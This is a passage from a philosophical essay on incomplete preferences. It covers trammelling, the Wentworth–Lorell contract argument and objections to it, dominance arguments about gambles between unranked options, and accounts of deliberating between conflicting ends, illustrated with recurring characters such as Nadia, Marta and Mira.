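If Nadia has to remember every offer she refuses, her gaps may gradually stop affecting what she does. Suppose she gives up the consultancy with the $500 bonus for the museum. She must then refuse the consultancy with any smaller bonus, as if she preferred the museum to it. Someone with a complete ranking would make the same choices if an evening at home were worth at least $7,750 to her. After enough such choices, Nadia might behave exactly as if she had filled all her gaps. Petersen calls this process "trammelling".

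Nadia's single refusal rules out offers worse than the one she turned down, but it does not commit her to valuing every evening at $7,750. If a library offers her a job that is no worse than anything she has refused, and her ranking has a gap between that job and the museum job, she may still choose either.

Petersen argues that no drift occurs when an agent knows all the possible offers in advance. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water placed in the opposite direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay, because it chose its destination arbitrarily.

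Wentworth objects that this only moves the drift to the beginning. Once the agent selects a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. For someone who cares about how the agent will behave, it may not matter that another plan was also permissible.

Petersen replies that no complete ranking captures the agent's choices across different situations. For example, if we modelled Nadia as ranking the museum and the consultancy with the $500 bonus equally, we would wrongly predict that a $100 raise at the museum would make her certain to choose it. This shows that she still has gaps in her ranking, but it does not fully answer Wentworth, who worries about what she does after she has adopted a plan.

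Drift is a more serious problem when the agent does not foresee later offers. Suppose Nadia chooses the museum over the consultancy with the $500 bonus, thinking the choice is final. The consultancy then unexpectedly offers her the job again with a $400 bonus. If she accepts, she will end up with something worse than the offer she turned down. To avoid that, she must stay at the museum, even though her ranking has a gap between the two jobs.

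Petersen proves limits on this when chance plays no part in which offers come next. If the new choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about, it can choose as freely as before. If new outcomes appear, it can still choose arbitrarily among options with gaps between them, provided none is worse than an option it could have had earlier.

He also proves a more general bound for agents whose options divide into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if it ranks paintings by beauty and medicines by effectiveness, but can't compare any painting with any medicine, it will always be free to choose between the best painting and the best medicine.

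Nadia's options do not divide into separate classes in this way. She prefers the museum at a salary $5,000 higher to both the museum at its present salary and the consultancy, but she cannot compare those two with each other. The general bound therefore does not apply to her. It covers gaps that no improvement could close, which are probably rarer than gaps like Nadia's.

### The contract argument

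Wentworth once thought that gaps were harmless, because a system that refuses to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy in either direction need not lose anything. But he and David Lorell later argued that an agent with gaps can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling them.

John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their ranking has a gap between anchovy and each of those two.

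Wentworth and Lorell's version has several random offers, but the argument works with one. Suppose the pair are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get one offer, with a 20% chance of anchovy, a 40% chance of pepperoni and a 40% chance of cheese. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni but make no other trade, because John won't let them trade mushroom for anchovy and David won't let them trade anchovy for pepperoni.

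Now suppose they sign a contract before they know which pizza they will start with. John agrees to stop blocking the exchange of mushroom for anchovy. David agrees to stop blocking the exchange of anchovy for pepperoni if a coin toss lands heads. John's concession moves them from mushroom to anchovy with a probability of 50% × 20%, or 10%. David's concession moves them from anchovy to pepperoni with a probability of 50% × 40% × 50%, which is also 10%.

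| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 50% |
| Pepperoni | 20% | 30% |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni. Since John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain. The coin matters because if David always gave way, they would end up with anchovy less often, and he might prefer no contract.

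Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but has no preference between C (anchovy) and either of them. We used this pattern, insensitivity to sweetening, to distinguish a gap from indifference. Preferences are "weakly incomplete" if they have gaps but do not contain this pattern. Weakly incomplete preferences fit a utility function, because we can give the same number to options the agent has no preference between.

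Either result of the coin toss removes the strong incompleteness. If it lands heads, the pair rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it lands tails, they still have a gap between pepperoni and anchovy, but they now rank both above mushroom, so we can treat pepperoni and anchovy as tied. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since an agent with them can gain by adding to them until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

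The argument can also apply to one person. If Nadia refuses any exchange that is worse according to either of her two utility functions, she behaves like John and David. She might therefore gain by committing in advance to some exchanges between the consultancy and the museum.

### What the contract depends on

Thornley makes the main objection, which is that John and David follow a short-sighted rule. Suppose they have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy and then pepperoni. Under their rule, John blocks the exchange for anchovy and they keep the mushroom. But if they look ahead, they can see that accepting both offers will get them pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom. The Caprice Rule requires them to accept, so they don't need a contract.

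An agent that cannot foresee the later offer will not know that it has missed anything, so its failure will give it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley therefore thinks the contract argument does not show that gaps lead a capable agent to complete its own preferences. At most, it shows that someone with foresight could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences for it.

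Wentworth replies that an agent can look ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come. In our one-offer example, John and David know only the probabilities. An agent with foresight could still compare whole plans. It could plan to accept anchovy in exchange for mushroom, and to toss a coin before deciding whether to accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. This plan gives the same probabilities as the contract and is better than blocking both exchanges on both utility functions, so an agent that chooses among such plans would prefer it. The agent would then behave as the contract requires in this situation, but could keep the gaps in its ranking in other situations.

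Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They suggest that this combination could arise if a designer, or a process such as evolution, shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent. They also suggest reformulating the argument so that an option's value includes what the agent could later trade it for. But an agent that considers later trades can also use a rule like Thornley's.

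The contract also requires John and David to agree about the probabilities. Suppose David thinks the chance of an anchovy offer is only 10%, and a cheese offer is correspondingly more likely. He then expects John's concession to move them to anchovy 5% of the time, and his own to move them away from anchovy 10% of the time. If he likes anchovy much more than pepperoni, he will refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell accept that different beliefs may prevent an agreement, although John and David might then gain by betting with each other.

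A single person has no one to disagree with, but still needs some idea of how often each offer will come. Suppose Nadia is short-sighted and must choose between the consultancy and the museum. There is a 50% chance that taking the museum job would later bring an offer of the consultancy job with a bonus. Otherwise, taking the consultancy job would later bring an offer of the museum job with a raise. If she takes the consultancy job with probability *p*, her chance of missing a better version of the job she chose is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is always 0.5, so committing herself to one job would not reduce it.

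If the museum has a 60% chance of leading to the improved consultancy offer, she can reduce the risk to 40% by committing to the museum. She could avoid the risk entirely if she knew which offer was coming and took that into account. Thornley's example shows that commitment partly makes up for a lack of foresight, but only when some opportunities are more likely than others.

An agent's gaps might also disappear without the agent gaining anything. Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between two options may have no reason to preserve it. If Nadia came to prefer the museum to the consultancy, she would choose the museum, which she does not mind doing now. A person with a strict preference usually has reason to resist losing it, because she would then choose things she now likes less. But that an agent may let its gaps close does not show that it has to close them.

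### Which assumption to give up

Someone who accepts Gustafsson's other principles can keep the gaps in her ranking only by rejecting separability. She must hold that an option she turned down and can no longer have can still affect what she should choose now. This is a smaller concession for her than it would be for the academic, because she only has to choose between options that her preferences leave open.

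Gustafsson must keep separability and deny that the past can legitimately settle such a choice. He must then maintain that precaution applies even to someone who knows she will never take the worse option. He can add that completeness is less demanding than it seems, because a person need not have already ranked every pair of options. She only needs to be disposed to rank them when she compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This answers the objection that nobody could have a complete ranking, but it doesn't give someone who has carefully compared two jobs and still has a gap any further reason to close it.

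Wentworth and Lorell do not need separability, but they must reject the assumption that the agent considers whole plans when it trades. An agent that considers whole plans can obtain the contract's gains without filling the gaps in its ranking in general. The contract can help an agent that does not consider them, but only if someone knows enough about future offers to set the terms.

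## Dominance arguments about gambles between unranked options

The money pumps against gaps need a series of offers, and Nadia can escape them by remembering what she has turned down. Another group of arguments needs only a single choice between two gambles, so memory doesn't help her. These arguments start from dominance principles, which rank one gamble above another because its prizes are better, and are meant to show that an agent with gaps must violate some principle that looks undeniable.

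### Two boxes and a coin

The best-known case, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, comes from Hare's *Take the sugar*. The prizes are again the egg and the album, and the person choosing ranks neither above the other, even when one comes with an extra dollar. A coin toss decides which object goes into which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. The person must take one box without knowing how the coin landed.

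| | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Egg | Album and $1 |
| Tails | Album | Egg and $1 |

Each box gives an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, but the right box adds a dollar either way. Lederman (2024) sets out one of Hare's arguments for taking the right box in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. The argument uses an imaginary third box, which holds the egg and $1 on heads, and the album and $1 on tails. The third box is better than the left box however the coin lands. It also offers the same chances of the same prizes as the right box, so the person should be indifferent between the third box and the right box. They should therefore prefer the right box to the left.

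One can also argue that the person may take the left box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between the egg and the album with a dollar. If it landed tails, the choice is between the album and the egg with a dollar. The person has no preference in either case. They can be sure that they would not prefer the right box if they knew how the coin had landed, so it is hard to see why they must prefer it now.

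Each argument relies on a general principle. Stochastic dominance compares two gambles by how likely each is to yield something at least as preferred as a given prize. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first is at least as likely to do this for every prize in either gamble, and more likely for at least one. In Hare's case, both boxes have a 50% chance of yielding something at least as preferred as the egg, but only the right box has any chance of yielding something at least as preferred as the egg with a dollar. The same is true of the album, so the right box dominates.

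Statewise maximality compares the gambles one state at a time. If, in every state, an agent may rationally lack a preference for the first gamble's prize over the second's, the principle permits her not to prefer the first gamble. The two principles conflict only when an agent's preferences have gaps. They agree when her preferences are complete and transitive, because the second gamble's prize would then be at least as good in every state.

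### The case for stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader 2017) argues that we should use stochastic dominance even when some prizes are unranked. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defends the same view, starting from the idea that a person may always adopt the attitudes she would have with full information.

That idea fails for other attitudes. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one gamble pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Anyone who knew the result would prefer one of the gambles, but someone who doesn't know it should be indifferent. Or suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, yet she may rationally decline both. A defender of statewise maximality must therefore explain why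 we may defer to an informed lack of preference but not to these other informed attitudes.

The defender might reply that gambles matter only as means to prizes, so we should compare two gambles by counting the states where one gives a preferred prize and treating the other states as favoring neither. Francis and Gustafsson show that this method leads to circular preferences. Suppose three states are equally likely.

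| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| Second gamble | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Third gamble | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

The first gamble beats the second in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. Similarly, the second beats the third only in state 2, and the third beats the first only in state 3, with the other outcomes unranked. The rule that produces this cycle is stricter than statewise maximality, so the cycle undermines one defence of the principle but does not refute it.

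Their direct argument adds an empty box as a prize. Everyone can rank it below the egg and the album, because it is worse than both in every respect. There are again three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| C | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| D | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Gambles A and B differ only in whether the egg arrives in state 1 or state 3. The agent can rank the egg against getting nothing, so the gap in her preferences plays no part here, and she should not care which of two equally likely states brings the egg. The Sure-Thing Principle lets an agent ignore states where two gambles give the same prize, so the album in state 2 shouldn't matter either. She should therefore be indifferent between A and B. By the same reasoning, she should be indifferent between B and C, and between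 C and D.

By transitivity, she is indifferent between A and D, which differ only in that the egg and the album are swapped. So she should not care which of two equally likely states brings the egg and which brings the album. In Hare's case, the left box would therefore be just as good if its contents on heads and tails were swapped. The right box is better than that swapped box in both states, so she should prefer it to the left box.

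The argument may seem to assume that the egg and the album can be compared. If swapping the egg with nothing is harmless because the egg is better than nothing by the same amount in each state, perhaps we could compare the egg with the album by how much better each is than nothing. Francis and Gustafsson reply that these amounts need not lie on a single scale. They doubt that rationality permits gaps at all, but argue that anyone who accepts them should keep stochastic dominance and give up statewise maximality.

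According to the related Never Worse Principle, if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps violates transitivity if it obeys this principle. To illustrate the conflict, suppose we sweeten the gambles in the last table by adding $1 to the egg in B, $1 to each object in C, and, in D, $1 to the album and $2 to the egg. Then it is reasonable to prefer B to A, C to B and D to C, since each step improves the agent's chances among prizes she can rank.

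Transitivity now requires her to prefer D to A. But the Never Worse Principle forbids that preference, because A never does worse than D. The two gambles have unranked prizes in the first two states, and both give nothing in the third. Doody adds that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against gaps. An agent who keeps the principle to protect her gaps would therefore face a stronger objection.

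### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

Someone with gaps in her preferences can accept all this and take the right box. Lederman's own puzzle is harder for her to answer. It concerns negative dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. The principle doesn't depend on which state brings which prize. It therefore permits a preference for the right box, because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg without it. If an agent's preferences are complete, the principle reduces to the obvious claim that one gamble is no better than another if the second's worst prize is at least as good as the first's best.

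Lederman imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. Within the range of the example, each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. She will make some trades, such as giving up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she doesn't rank keeping what she owns against either of two other trades: gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks.

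A coin toss will now decide which of these two trades she makes. Negative dominance implies that she should not prefer the toss to what she owns, because she prefers neither result to it. In a proof that uses a four-sided die, Lederman shows that independence, together with her attitude to gambles on a single good, implies that she should prefer the toss.

| Die | First game | Improved game | Final game |
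|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | −4 marbles, +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |

Mira is indifferent between what she owns and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. The first game is an equal mixture of these two gambles, so by independence she is indifferent between it and what she owns.

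The improved game adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another, and takes nothing away, so she prefers it to what she owns.

In the improved game, rolls of 2 and 3 both win her four marbles, and differ only in whether she loses four matchsticks or none. She values that even chance the same as a sure loss of two matchsticks. Rolls of 1 and 4 both win her four matchsticks, and she values the even chance of losing four marbles or none the same as a sure loss of two marbles. By independence, she can replace each pair with its equivalent, which produces the final game. The final game has the same chances and prizes as the coin toss between the two trades. She must therefore prefer the toss to what she owns, so negative dominance fails.

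Mira can't avoid the conflict just by disliking risk or by valuing each extra marble less than the last. In a more technical paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) derives the conflict from weaker assumptions, including that any gamble on a single good is exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst results. The conflict arises only if Mira is unable to rank some trade in each direction, even though the average of the two trades is clearly an improvement. That is natural for someone who can't decide how much one good is worth in terms of the other.

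Nadia's preferences fit this pattern. Suppose a coin toss will either give her an extra evening at home and cut her salary by $6,900, or take away an evening and raise her salary by $7,100. If an evening is worth $6,000 to her, she loses $900 from the first result and gains $1,100 from the second. If an evening is worth $8,000, she gains $1,100 from the first and loses $900 from the second. She has a gap between her present position and each result, but the toss gains her $100 on average on both utility functions. An agent who follows a set of utility functions in this way satisfies independence but violates negative dominance.

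Mira's case also gives a new argument against statewise maximality. Suppose that in one gamble she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first is worth nothing to her on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But she doesn't prefer its outcome to the first gamble's in either state. Statewise maximality therefore permits her not to prefer the second gamble, even though that preference follows from her attitude to each good taken separately. This argument does not rely on independence.

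### Gaps in value

A further argument concerns which lives and outcomes are better, not what anyone prefers. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024, revised 2025), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue that negative dominance conflicts with a weak Pareto principle if value is incomplete. Under this Pareto principle, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

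Suppose that for any person, an artist's life is neither better nor worse than a banker's, nor exactly as good. One coin toss decides which of these lives two people, Ann and Ben, will each have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Second lottery | Both are artists, and Ann's life is slightly better | Both are bankers |

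Both lotteries give Ben an even chance of each life. They do the same for Ann, except that the second makes her life as an artist slightly better. The Pareto principle therefore implies that the second lottery is better overall. But each of its possible outcomes is unranked against each outcome of the first, so negative dominance implies that it is not better.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears's 2024 version, *Share the Sugar*, lists three auxiliary assumptions for this argument:

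- **Richness:** the outcomes and lotteries that the example needs are among those that we can compare.
- **Incomparability Transmission:** if two outcomes differ only in which of two unranked lives one person has, the outcomes are unranked too.
- **Small Improvements:** if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone and leave it unranked against both.

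A general rule that an option is better if it is better for one person and not worse for the other leads to circular rankings, just as the rule that treated unranked states as neutral did. So we can't conclude that the second lottery is better when the coin lands heads merely because it is then better for Ann and not worse for Ben.

The argument doesn't use independence, and Tarsney and colleagues extend it to views on which existing is neither better nor worse than never existing. It is about value, so it applies to Nadia's preferences only with a further premise connecting value to rational preference. Even if one of her jobs must be better for her than the other, or exactly as good, she may not know how they compare, and rationality may permit her to leave them unranked. A person could also settle on a preference between two careers that are incomparable in value. Lederman's puzzle has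 a version about value too, with achievement and happiness in place of matchsticks and marbles.

### Which principle to drop

An agent with a complete ranking who maximises expected utility satisfies stochastic dominance, statewise maximality, negative dominance and independence. An agent with gaps in her ranking, like Mira, cannot satisfy all four and must give up at least one. How serious a problem this is depends on which principle she gives up.

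Statewise maximality seems easy to give up, and without it Hare's case is no longer a problem. The harder choice is between negative dominance and independence. Lederman finds negative dominance very compelling. Mira has no preference when she can choose freely between her present holdings and the two trades. If a coin toss instead decides between the trades, it seems bizarre that she should clearly prefer the toss to keeping what she has, since she doesn't care about coin tosses as such.

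Francis and Gustafsson think this gives too much weight to overall rankings. In their example, a job offers either a fixed package of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and each extra day of holiday equally could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the gamble, although she can't rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes. She can prefer it for its higher expected pay and holiday without having an overall preference between the packages.

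Repeating the gamble supports their view. If Mira plays her coin toss twice, there is an even chance that she will make each trade once and end up with two more of each good. She prefers that result to what she owns now, so negative dominance permits her to prefer playing twice. But she values each extra marble and matchstick as much as the last, so it would be odd if two tosses could be worth having when one was not.

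Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps negative dominance but weakens independence, and proves it consistent, but doubts that it is correct. Some theories of risk aversion also reject independence, though Lederman sees no obvious link between their reasons and Mira's. Anyone who weakens independence must also answer the money pump argument for it.

In the argument about value, Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incompleteness would most naturally give up negative dominance. Some egalitarians reject the Pareto principle because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be, but that objection has nothing to do with incompleteness. Negative dominance and the Pareto principle also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when value is complete. In one such case, a lottery gives every possible person better prospects than the alternative does, yet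 it is certain to make total welfare negative, while the alternative is certain to make it positive. At least one of the two principles therefore already has exceptions, which makes it easier to accept another exception.

The remaining response is to fill the gaps in the ranking, which Lederman calls the "nuclear option". Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that it would be strange for principles about lotteries to determine how two lives compare, when the value of the lives seems more fundamental. Nadia could make a similar complaint about her preferences. Ranking the museum first would satisfy the principles as well as ranking the consultancy first, so the principles give her no reason to prefer either job.

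## Philosophical accounts of deliberation between conflicting ends

None of these principles determines which job Nadia should prefer, so she has to deliberate. Philosophers of practical reasoning disagree about what deliberation involves. She might consult a ranking she already has, form one as she deliberates, or decide without one.

Decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent already has a consistent ranking of her preferences. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, says that they picture people as carrying a stock of beliefs and desires from one decision to the next. He challenges this picture with an experiment in which students compared job offers that differed only in salary and holiday. Most of them chose $36,500 with 5 days' holiday over $31,500 with 15 days. Later the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days as good as the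 offer with 15. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the offer with the longer holiday. Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the task in front of them.

He also argues that nobody could be required to have one coherent ranking for every possible decision. Such a ranking would have to cover complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle, which no human can grasp. Kim compares the demand to playing people sounds too high for human ears and insisting that they rank them transitively. On his view, a rational person must first be coherent within a particular decision problem. This leaves open whether Nadia, who has only two jobs to think about, must rank them.

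### Specifying the ends

Suppose a hospital offers one of its doctors, Marta, the job of department head. She has children aged six and nine. If she accepts, she will be home for dinner on two weekdays instead of four. She wants to be a good parent and to do the most demanding work she can do well, and these ends conflict when stated this way.

Aristotle seemed to hold that we deliberate only about means. Aurel Kolnai replied in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that we deliberate about ends too. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976), David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's phrase for "means" also covers whatever an end consists in. Someone who wants an interesting holiday often knows how to book one but has only a vague idea of what would count as interesting. Likewise, Marta knows how to get home for dinner but has to work out whether being a good parent to her two children consists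 in being there four nights a week. Wiggins doubted that people's concerns come in a fixed order before they face a situation where those concerns matter.

Henry Richardson developed this idea into a method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end by adding detail about when, how or for whom she will pursue it, so that whatever meets the specified end also meets the original one. Marta might specify "be a good parent" as "be someone the children can count on at times they know in advance", and her other end as "lead the department within hours I can plan around". These no longer conflict if the hospital will set her late evenings in advance, so she asks whether it will.

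A person might specify an end in a way that merely excuses her conduct. Marta, for example, could have decided that being a good parent means earning a lot of money. Richardson answers that a specification must fit the person's other commitments, much as a hypothesis must fit her other beliefs. Marta can ask whether she would accept "I provide for them" from a colleague who never saw his children. This test excludes some specifications, but two incompatible ones might pass it equally well, and then she needs some other way to choose.

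Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that we learn what matters to us partly by trying things, and that pleasure and disappointment are evidence about it. If Marta takes the post for a term, she may discover that her children hardly notice a late dinner but mind a lot when she answers messages all weekend. Millgram also thought that people often become able to compare two ends through this kind of learning, so they cannot need the comparison before they start. But a term in the post might change what Marta cares about as well as reveal it, and if it goes badly, she can't get back that time with her children.

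If the hospital agrees to fixed hours, Marta may end up ranking the post with fixed hours first, declining the post second, and the original offer third. That ranking is consistent, and she would have formed it while deliberating, without ever ranking her work against her children.

### Weighing the same ends

If the hospital refuses to fix her hours, Marta can still weigh the work against the lost evenings. She might accept the post if it took up one evening a week and turn it down if it took up three.

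Weighing explains this sensitivity to amounts better than specification does. Children can count on a parent who is reliably away one evening a week, or three, so both versions of the post satisfy the specified end. Weighing also explains why Marta might accept the post and still be sorry about every dinner she misses, because an outweighed consideration still counts for something. If missing dinner on Tuesday is no failure by her new standard, it is less clear what she has to be sorry about. Richardson could answer that she keeps the original end alongside the specified one and has fallen short of the original.

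On the other hand, an account of weighing that takes the weights as given doesn't explain where Marta got them, or why it helped her to think about what the children need. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) separate the two activities in a formal model. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on which propositions motivate her and on a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of those propositions. She prefers one option to another if the combination true of it ranks higher.

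Suppose two propositions initially motivate Marta: that she is home most evenings, and that her work stretches her. If she declines the post, only the first is true, and if she accepts it, only the second is, so her weighing relation must rank one above the other. She then stops caring how many evenings she is home and cares instead that the children know when she will be home. Now both motivating propositions are true if she accepts the post on fixed hours, but only one is true if she declines. She therefore prefers the post, as long as she ranks both being true above only one being true.

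Marta's weighing relation can stay the same throughout, even though the list of propositions it had to compare changed. Dietrich and List deliberately leave open how a proposition comes to motivate someone, so their model applies only after the deliberation that Richardson and Millgram describe. They also assume that each set of motivating reasons yields a complete and transitive ranking, so the model cannot show that Marta would reach one if her reasons stayed opposed.

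### Choosing without a ranking

Marta may think for weeks about the post as first offered and still have no preference between accepting and declining, yet not be indifferent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. If Marta's options are incommensurable, her reasons make both eligible but don't determine which she should choose. If she accepts, she does so because the work is worth doing, which is a good reason, though she also had a good reason to decline.

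Raz thought that having certain relationships partly consists in refusing to make some comparisons. Someone who would sell an afternoon with a friend for the right price doesn't understand friendship. Yet good friends take jobs in distant cities, partly for the money, so they don't give friendship lexical priority over money. They refuse a certain kind of exchange, and a list of their priorities would not show that.

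Ruth Chang thinks Marta's options may be comparable after all. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart with that of Michelangelo, and finds that neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal. She then imagines Talentlessi, a sculptor so bad that Mozart was clearly more creative. A long series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, connects Talentlessi with Michelangelo. If one slight improvement can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that two things can be better, worse, equal or, in a fourth relation, "on a par".

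Critics distrust her step from each sculptor to the next because the same form of argument would show that adding single grains of sand never makes a heap. John Broome instead holds that "more creative" is vague, and that it is indeterminate which of the two men was more creative. All three accounts allow Marta to have a gap in her preferences, but they explain it differently.

Chang also holds that a person can respond to parity by committing herself. By putting her will behind the post, Marta gives herself a new reason to take it, which may make it what she has most reason to do. This commitment would protect her from some money pumps. If someone later offered her old job back on slightly worse terms, she would refuse because she now prefers the post, so her refusal would respect Decision-Tree Separability. But she would no longer have a gap between the two jobs. The obvious objection is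 that people can't make a choice right by willing it. Chang accepts this wherever their other reasons already decide the matter, and claims the power only for cases where those reasons leave it undecided.

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their ends. He treated such a person as suspending judgement between several ways of evaluating her options. She may choose an option only if it is best according to at least one of them. This rule is stricter than Sen's maximality, which permits any option unless she prefers another to it.

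We can see the difference if a law firm makes Nadia an offer. The work is as dull as the consultancy's, but it pays $82,200 and she would be home for dinner on three workdays. The table again gives each job's worth as an equivalent salary at the consultancy.

| Job | Evening worth $6,000 | Evening worth $7,500 | Evening worth $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
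| Museum | $87,000 | $90,000 | $91,000 |
| Law firm | $88,200 | $89,700 | $90,200 |

The law firm beats the museum if an evening is worth $6,000 and beats the consultancy if it is worth $8,000. Nadia therefore has no settled preference between the law firm and either of the others, and maximality permits all three. But Levi's rule excludes the law firm because it is not the best option at any value from $6,000 to $8,000. However Nadia resolved her conflict, she would think choosing the law firm had been a mistake.

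The two rules agree again if Nadia can toss a fair coin to choose between the consultancy and the museum. The toss is worth $300 more on average than the law firm, whatever an evening is worth. If she judges gambles by their averages, she prefers the toss, and maximality now excludes the law firm as well. Someone who accepts negative dominance would object to that preference, because Nadia prefers neither the consultancy nor the museum to the law firm.

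When several options pass Levi's test, the agent may choose between them using a secondary consideration, such as avoiding the worst result. Nadia might take the consultancy for that reason. She would still not have decided that an evening at home is worth less than $7,500, and she might choose differently next time.

### Whether she has a ranking all the same

Defenders of completeness can reply that Marta and Nadia already have more than these accounts suggest. Gustafsson's calculator analogy in *Money-Pump Arguments* implies that they need only a procedure for comparing options, not a stored ranking.

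This answers Kim's complaint, but Marta has already compared her options and still has a gap in her ranking. A procedure that returned "no ranking" for some pairs could be just as compact as a calculator's. A calculator also gives the same sum however the question is put, whereas the students' procedures gave opposite answers depending on whether the students chose between jobs or named a salary. Gustafsson could call this a fault in the students, but then having a procedure is not enough.

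Other writers hold that choice reveals a ranking. If Marta accepts the post, an observer can construct a complete ranking that places accepting above declining. But she may have accepted because she preferred the post, because she was indifferent and had to choose, because she had no ranking of the two options and picked one, or because she committed herself in Chang's sense. Even a full list of which options she finds acceptable in each situation may not settle which explanation is right. Where she finds both acceptable, the observer records a tie, though she may have thought them impossible to compare. Slightly improving one option can reveal the difference, but only by adding a new choice.

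An agent's behaviour is representable as complete if some complete ranking fits her choices. Her deliberation is complete if she ranks the options when she compares them, or is disposed to. Her behaviour can be representable as complete even if her deliberation is incomplete, for instance if she settles every unranked pair by a fixed habit that happens to match a consistent ranking.

Gustafsson himself points out that if every tie in an agent's complete and transitive ranking were replaced with a gap that affected her choices in exactly the same way, she would be no easier to exploit. This is why he includes insensitivity to souring in his definition of a gap. Exploitation arguments therefore bear on gaps only through the choices that gaps lead to. They give an agent no reason to change how she deliberates if some habit already keeps her from making exploitable choices. Gustafsson's remaining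 objection is that such habits may violate separability.

### Reasoning with preferences

If Marta did want to fill her gaps, it is not obvious that she could do so by reasoning. John Broome raised the general problem in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), which begins with a list of things rationality requires, such as not having contradictory beliefs and not intending what one believes to be impossible. Describing a requirement doesn't explain how anyone comes to satisfy it. People can often satisfy the requirements on beliefs by reasoning, and Broome asks whether they can do the same with preferences.

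Thinking about one's preferences may not change them. Suppose Marta notices that she prefers the post on fixed hours to declining, and declining to the post as first offered, and infers that she ought to prefer fixed hours to the original offer. She has gained a belief about her preferences, but the preferences themselves may stay the same. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) distinguishes reasoning about attitudes, through which people discover them, from reasoning in attitudes, through which people form them. To reason in her preferences, Marta would think about the options themselves: fixed hours rather than declining, declining rather than the original offer, so fixed hours rather than the original offer.

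Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, represent a reasoner as following rules, each of which adds a new attitude whenever she already has certain others. They prove that what such reasoning can achieve differs between kinds of requirement of rationality.

Marta's inference makes her preferences satisfy an instance of transitivity, which requires anyone who has certain preferences to have a further one too. A person can always come to satisfy requirements of this form by following rules, without making consistent attitudes inconsistent.

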